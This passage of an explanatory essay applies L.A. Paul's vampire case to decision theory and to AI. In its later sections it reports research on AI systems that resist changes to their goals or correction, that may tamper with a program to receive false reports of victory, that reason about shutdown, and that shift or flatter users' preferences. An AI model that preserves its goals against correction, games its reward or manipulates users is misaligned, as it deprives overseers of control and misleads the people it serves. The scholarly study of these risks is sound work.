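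One could describe the outcome as reaching the summit after a dangerous climb. Randell objects that this counts the risk as part of the outcome, whereas under the theory behind the method, chances are valuable only for the goods they might bring. This reply isn't fully convincing, because a climber at the summit knows she has survived the ascent and can still value having taken the risk. Randell's argument also fits the vampire case less well than it fits mountaineering or teaching, where a new teacher can take pride in not becoming as jaded as her colleagues. You would have no control over what the bite did to you, and Randell concedes that escaping a risk outside your control is nothing to be proud of.

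### Would the vampire still be you?

Even if all the numbers are comparable, Paul thinks that adding them together misrepresents the choice. She raised this objection in the comments on Pettigrew's 2014 post, which gives the example of a woman who values being childless at 1 and having a child at −1, but who will come to value having a child at 2 if she has one. By his method, she should have the child, and he says this seems right to him. Paul objects that the woman is happily childless, and that Pettigrew's method would require her, in order to be rational, to replace herself with a kind of person she does not want to be.

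Paul developed the criticism in her 2022 review of Pettigrew's book. As Chan reports it, she argues that he treats your future selves as third parties, because his formula closely resembles those for combining the preferences of different people in a group. But in the vampire case you are deciding whether to become a vampire yourself, which is different from reaching a compromise with someone else.

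Pettigrew could answer that people make this kind of compromise all the time. Someone who saves for retirement gives up things she wants now for what she will want at 70, and few people find this alienating. But she probably expects to care about much the same things at 70, and can imagine being that older person. If the bite would change what you care about most, you may have no such connection to the vampire you would become, and it is fair to ask why its happiness should count as a benefit to you.

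The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will corrupt him. He tells his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses his ideals. Chan uses a similar thought against Pascal's Wager, the argument that you should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. She argues that if faith would turn a non-believer into someone else, the believer's eternal happiness would not benefit the non-believer. By becoming someone else, Chan means losing your practical identity, which consists of the preferences, goals and outlook that matter to self-interest. You could lose this and still be the same person metaphysically.

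If this is right, a self-interested chooser should set w at 1 in the vampire example. The bite then scores 20 and you refuse, however delighted the vampire would be. But if every large change in preferences has this effect, the argument proves too much. In *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, Sebo and Paul (2021) count growing from ten years old to thirty as a gradual transformation, and a ten-year-old surely has a stake in the happiness of the adult they will become. Sebo and Paul also note that such changes need not alter personal identity.

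The kind of change probably matters as well as its size. Chan cites studies in which people treated moral character and personality as most central to who someone is. By that standard, Paul's vegetarian neighbour, who was appalled by vampires before becoming one, is more plausibly a different person afterwards than someone who only gains sharper hearing and a dislike of garlic.

### Transforming yourself by choosing

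In all these accounts, you choose first and are transformed afterwards. Chang thinks that some choices transform you as you make them. Her account starts from cases where the ordinary reasons for two options, which she calls given reasons, don't determine which to choose. Suppose that having a child would make your life better in some ways and worse in others, and that neither having a child nor remaining childless is better overall. The two options need not be equally good. If they were, any small improvement to one would make it better, but the offer of a part-time nanny might not make having a child the better option. Chang says that such options are "on a par".

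Chang argues that when options are on a par, you can give yourself a new reason to choose one by committing yourself to some feature of it, such as the bond between parent and child. You may then have most reason to have the child, and you have changed who you are, because having a child is now the better choice for you. Picking an option without committing yourself in this way is not enough. If you have a child because your friends are all having them, Chang says that you have drifted. Someone who accepts the bite only because her friends have all become vampires has drifted in the same way.

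The obvious objection is that people could create reasons at will. A gangster could give himself a reason to shoot an enemy in the kneecaps simply by deciding to do it. Chang answers that given reasons come first, and a commitment can decide a choice only when they don't settle it. The gangster therefore cannot use a commitment to outweigh the reasons against shooting anyone. This rules out the worst cases. But where options are on a par, you could commit to either and would then have most reason to choose it, so you can't use her account to decide which commitment to make. Chang would presumably accept this, since she thinks being rational involves creating reasons for yourself as well as responding to the ones you find.

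Chang's account helps with the vampire's offer only if becoming a vampire leaves you a person and your given reasons have run out. She sets vampires aside "if vampires aren't people", but Paul's vampires have friends and give advice, so they would probably qualify. The second condition is harder to meet. If your present preferences determine your given reasons, those reasons favour staying human by 60 to 20, and no commitment can overturn that.

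The position changes if your future preferences also count but nothing determines exactly how much. Suppose that any weight w between 0.3 and 0.6 is reasonable. The bite then scores from 48 to 69, against 60 for staying human, and a small improvement to either option would not settle the choice. This is at least close to what Chang means by parity. You could then commit to the friends who have already become vampires, or to the life you have now, and that commitment would give you a reason to choose accordingly. But you would commit to becoming a vampire while you were still human, and the bite might remove that commitment along with everything else you cared about.

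## How has the case been used in thinking about AI?

Writers on AI have applied Paul's ideas to two problems. AI systems can change what their users want, and an AI system might be able to change its own goals. Papers on these problems rarely use the vampire case itself. More often, they cite Paul's wider account of transformative experience or study the same problem without citing her.

### Technology that changes its users

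Paul herself has applied the vampire case to technology. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), she and the hosts, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, discussed whether you should judge social media by the preferences you have before you start using it or by those you have afterwards, when you may have become a kind of vampire for attention. They thought the stakes were higher than with ordinary persuasion. If a product changes the preferences people would use to judge it, they have little basis for deciding whether to use it, and it is hard to say what informed consent would mean.

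Social media is an easier case than the vampire's offer in some respects, because you can try an app for a week, delete it, and talk to people who have quit. But someone offered the chance to become a vampire knows they have a choice to make, whereas a social media user may change gradually without ever facing a decision, while the company that causes the change makes money from it.

### Whose preferences should an AI system serve?

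Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They list Paul's book in their references but don't use the vampire case in their examples.

In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should obey. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly and be truly satisfied, although she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the first request.

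In the model, θ stands for a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) is how good she would consider it, in that state of mind, for the AI to take action a and so move the world from s to s′. The AI's actions can also change θ. One way to score the system is to let the person judge each step by the preferences she has at the time:

U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

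Carroll and colleagues show what can go wrong with an AI that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100 because he dislikes it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure at 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, three exposures score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI and find a flaw in each.

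| Objective | Whose preferences count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The system can lock in her early preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help her preferences improve on that course |
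| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | The AI may be able to do very little |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | The AI is less capable and may still choose clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have; none may rate the AI's behaviour below inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

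Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly follow the real-time objective. Chatbot developers commonly train their models on people's ratings of finished answers, which is closer to the final-reward objective. Carroll and colleagues think this helps explain why chatbots flatter people, since winning over the rater can earn an answer a good rating.

Relying on initial preferences doesn't always prevent unwanted change, though it seems safer. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he loses 10 units per step by his new preferences.

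Making the system plan less far ahead does not always solve the problem either. Suppose you would lose 200 units at once by becoming a vampire, but would then rate each later year 30 units higher than a human year. Under the real-time objective, a system planning five years ahead would leave you human, while one planning ten years ahead would turn you into a vampire. Systems that plan only a short way ahead also have other faults, such as offering clickbait that gets attention now but loses trust later.

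Like Pettigrew's global utility, the real-time objective counts the preferences of several selves. But in Pettigrew's formula each self judges the whole life, so your present self can object to the centuries you would spend as a vampire. Under the real-time objective, your present self judges only the present, and the vampire judges everything after the bite. ParetoUD gives every self a veto. If you now value vampire life at 20 and human life at 60, the system is not allowed to turn you into a vampire, however much you would enjoy being one. It also could not help you through any change that you oppose now but would later be grateful for.

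Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of Bob's case also fits a different story in which the AI's influence seems desirable, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine which objective is right. They assume that the system knows every set of preferences a person might have and how each would arise. This removes Paul's problem of not knowing what the outcome is like, but the conflict between selves remains. They are still fairly optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

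### Changing your values or learning what they were

If you try durian and love it, you have probably learned about tastes you already had, and an AI assistant should use your new answer. A vampire's bite that makes you love darkness changes what you want, so your earlier love of daylight was not a mistake.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people whose moral choices changed over time, raises a question similar to Paul's. It treats the reason for a change as crucial. If participants were still working out what they preferred, an AI should follow their later, better-formed preferences. Other changes may deserve less weight, for example if the later choices involved less deliberation.

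Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so an AI cannot treat preferences as basic facts. On this view, an experience could change a person's values as well as reveal them. There is some evidence that people construct preferences on the spot. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, describe an experiment in which people were asked about attending a professor's poetry reading. Those first asked whether they would pay $10 to attend had a higher opinion of the event than those first asked whether they would attend if paid $10. An AI assistant that asks people what they want may therefore affect their answers.

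Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant instead of just satisfying preferences. For example, it might remind Alice why she made her first request before ordering her food. The proposal is sensible, but the difficulty remains because people also disagree about when a good assistant should help someone become a different person.

### Prediction and value lock-in

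*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) combines Paul's wider idea with Ullmann-Margalit's account of big decisions. An AI can estimate your chance of getting a job or a place at university, but Ji argues that it cannot settle what it will mean to become the person who lives that future. The danger is that a score or ranking makes this uncertainty look like the ordinary kind that more data would reduce. People may then drift into a life, or let a system talk them into it, while believing that they chose it.

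Ji opens with a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. A chatbot praised them, invented a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to a meeting that never took place. The problem was the chatbot's false claims, and accurate information would have protected him. Ji's other example fits Paul's case better. A student chooses computer science because AI makes it look valuable, while AI is also changing what a career in computing will be.

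Ji accepts that predictions can be useful. The replies to Paul about testimony and fine-graining suggest that they can be more useful than Ji allows, at least for someone whose values will not change much. Ji wants systems to state what they cannot know and which values their advice assumes, and institutions to give people second chances when the advice fails.

In the introduction to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) cite Paul and Pettigrew as part of a case against freezing people's preferences. They take from Paul the idea that some experiences transform people, and infer that holding someone to her current values may prevent such experiences. They also take up Pettigrew's proposal to weigh past, present and future values together.

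Their model has a person's values V and an assistant's picture of those values, M. At each step the assistant updates its picture and also pulls the person towards it:

new M = (1 − λ)M + λV

pull on V = α(M − V)

Suppose your values have moved from 0 to 10 on a scale, but the assistant still places you at 0. If α is 0.2, the assistant pulls you back by 2 points, and if λ is 0.1, its estimate of your values moves forward by only 1. In simulations of whole populations, Tomašev and colleagues find that an assistant that does not adapt can stop people's values from keeping up with a changing society, an effect they call value lock-in.

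Paul's work supports their conclusion less strongly than they suggest. She doesn't argue that people ought to undergo transformative experiences, and she thinks it is acceptable to turn down the bite because you prefer the self you have. The equations also don't use her account of unknowable experience or Pettigrew's weights. They assume that some set of values best suits each social environment, and that people do better the closer their values are to it. These assumptions make it bad to keep the same values when the environment changes. This may be a useful model of how societies adapt, but it does not determine whether a particular person should let an assistant change her.

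### A machine facing Paul's choice

McCoy and Ullman apply Paul's argument to a machine that must decide whether to change itself. Their paper comes from a symposium on her book, but its main example is Penelope deciding whether to remarry rather than the vampire. The machine has credences and a utility function, and it maximises expected utility. They grant that Paul's argument applies to it, because it cannot adequately simulate itself after the change or choose reasonably across a change in its central preferences. They then ask whether it would agonise over the choice, by which they mean what kind of computation might correspond to agony, not whether the machine would feel anything.

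The amount of computing a decision takes doesn't explain why Penelope suffers over hers. She has only two options, while a riddle about 300 urns can take a lot of thought and still be fun. High stakes don't explain it either, because if gold lies behind one of two identical doors, you just pick a door. People also enjoy imagining transformative choices. This counts against the idea that the machine breaks down and returns an error, as a program for understanding sentences might when given nonsense, because imagining the choice should cause the same breakdown.

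McCoy and Ullman think people may agonise because choosing permanently closes off other futures. A simple machine wouldn't agonise unless its designers also gave it a preference for keeping options open. Their account plausibly explains why the vampire's offer would be painful, but they concede too quickly that the machine cannot choose. It could assign credences to its possible futures, as Pettigrew suggests, and judge them all by its current utility function.

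### Why an agent might keep its goals

An agent that judges the future in this way will usually refuse to change its goals. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A later summary on his website, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a chess robot that resists learning to value checkers because it would then play less chess. Omohundro studies the same problem as Paul without using her case.

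In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when the argument holds. They imagine a chess program that discovers a bug allowing it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Suppose the program now averages 0.6 per step, would average 0.1 if it stopped caring about chess, and weights each step 0.9 times as much as the one before. A constant score of x is then worth x/(1 − 0.9) = 10x in total.

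| Type of agent | How it judges the change | Keep the goal | Change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present one, without foreseeing that it will act differently | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present one, foreseeing how it will act | 6 | 1 |

The numbers are invented, but the results match the theorems. The hedonistic agent makes the change, the ignorant agent is indifferent and might damage itself by accident, and the realistic agent keeps its goal. In the vampire example, a hedonistic agent would count only the 90 it would feel later and accept the bite, while a realistic agent would count 20 and refuse.

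The proof assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy, that it knows what each modification would do, and that its utility function does not depend on the modifications themselves. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, such as making its code faster. It could also tamper with the chessboard program so that it receives false reports of victory, which the theorem does not rule out.

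By the same reasoning, an agent may still change its goals if that serves its present ones, such as when the alternative is shutdown, or when it is poor and a marketer will pay it to promote a product. You might likewise accept the bite if the vampires would otherwise kill you. Everitt and colleagues also point out that preserving goals is not always desirable. If designers give a realistic agent the wrong goal, it will resist correction, and an agent meant to learn its values over time may rewrite itself so that it stops learning.

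This doesn't settle whose preferences should count. Everitt and colleagues measure success by the agent's original utility function, and they acknowledge that the realistic agent's success by that measure is nearly tautological. The measure makes sense for a designer who wants the original goal achieved. But it judges a choice by the agent's present preferences, a standard Pettigrew disputes for people.

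Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent, even an artificial one, to keep its goals. They reason that if you give up a goal today and don't achieve it tomorrow, you never fail at a goal while you have it. A critic in an online discussion of the paper imagines Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue but will lose that goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic says Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows her decision means it won't be.

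The critic seems right if Marian wants the wall to be blue regardless of what she later wants. If she wants it blue only as long as she cares about it, like someone who wants to visit a water park only if she will still enjoy it, she loses nothing by giving up the goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reaches a more modest version of Omohundro's conclusion: decision theory biases even an agent with randomly selected desires towards preserving them, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

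### How much is such an agent like a prospective vampire?

The chess program most resembles Paul's case in that its preferences change. After it sets its score to 1, it will report complete satisfaction, but that is a poor reason to make the change, just as the happiness of Paul's bitten neighbour is a poor reason to become a vampire. The change may also be permanent in practice, because even if the program saved a copy of its old utility function, it would have no reason to restore it afterwards.

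The comparison is much weaker for Paul's other difficulty. An agent with an explicit utility function may be able to read the proposed replacement and test a copy of itself that uses it. Everitt and colleagues' model doesn't represent what it is like to be the agent, so there may be no experience for the agent to learn about. The agent could still have ordinary uncertainty about what the modified version would do. Goals that emerge from training and aren't written down as a function would be harder to inspect, but this wouldn't by itself show that the systems have experiences.

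People also care about which preferences they have. You might refuse the bite partly because you don't want to be someone who enjoys drinking blood. Everitt and colleagues' assumption excludes such concerns, so their agent protects its goal only because an agent with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one.

Little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply Paul's case to self-modification, and recent research on self-improving systems mostly addresses other questions. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines when changes that raise an agent's utility also damage its ability to learn. An agent might adopt an edit because it performs well on the evidence so far, but the edit could make the agent worse at learning from new evidence. This is a reason to distrust an attractive change even when the agent can inspect it, but it doesn't involve an experience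 the agent can't know in advance.

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports an experiment with coding agents that worked under different statements of values, such as openness or conservation. When the agents could rewrite those values at every round, the differences in their performance on one programming benchmark shrank to roughly a third, as the best-performing values did worse and the worst-performing did better. Evidently, not all the agents kept their original values, but this is only a weak test of Omohundro's argument, because a written statement of values may not work like a utility function that an agent uses to judge its own future.
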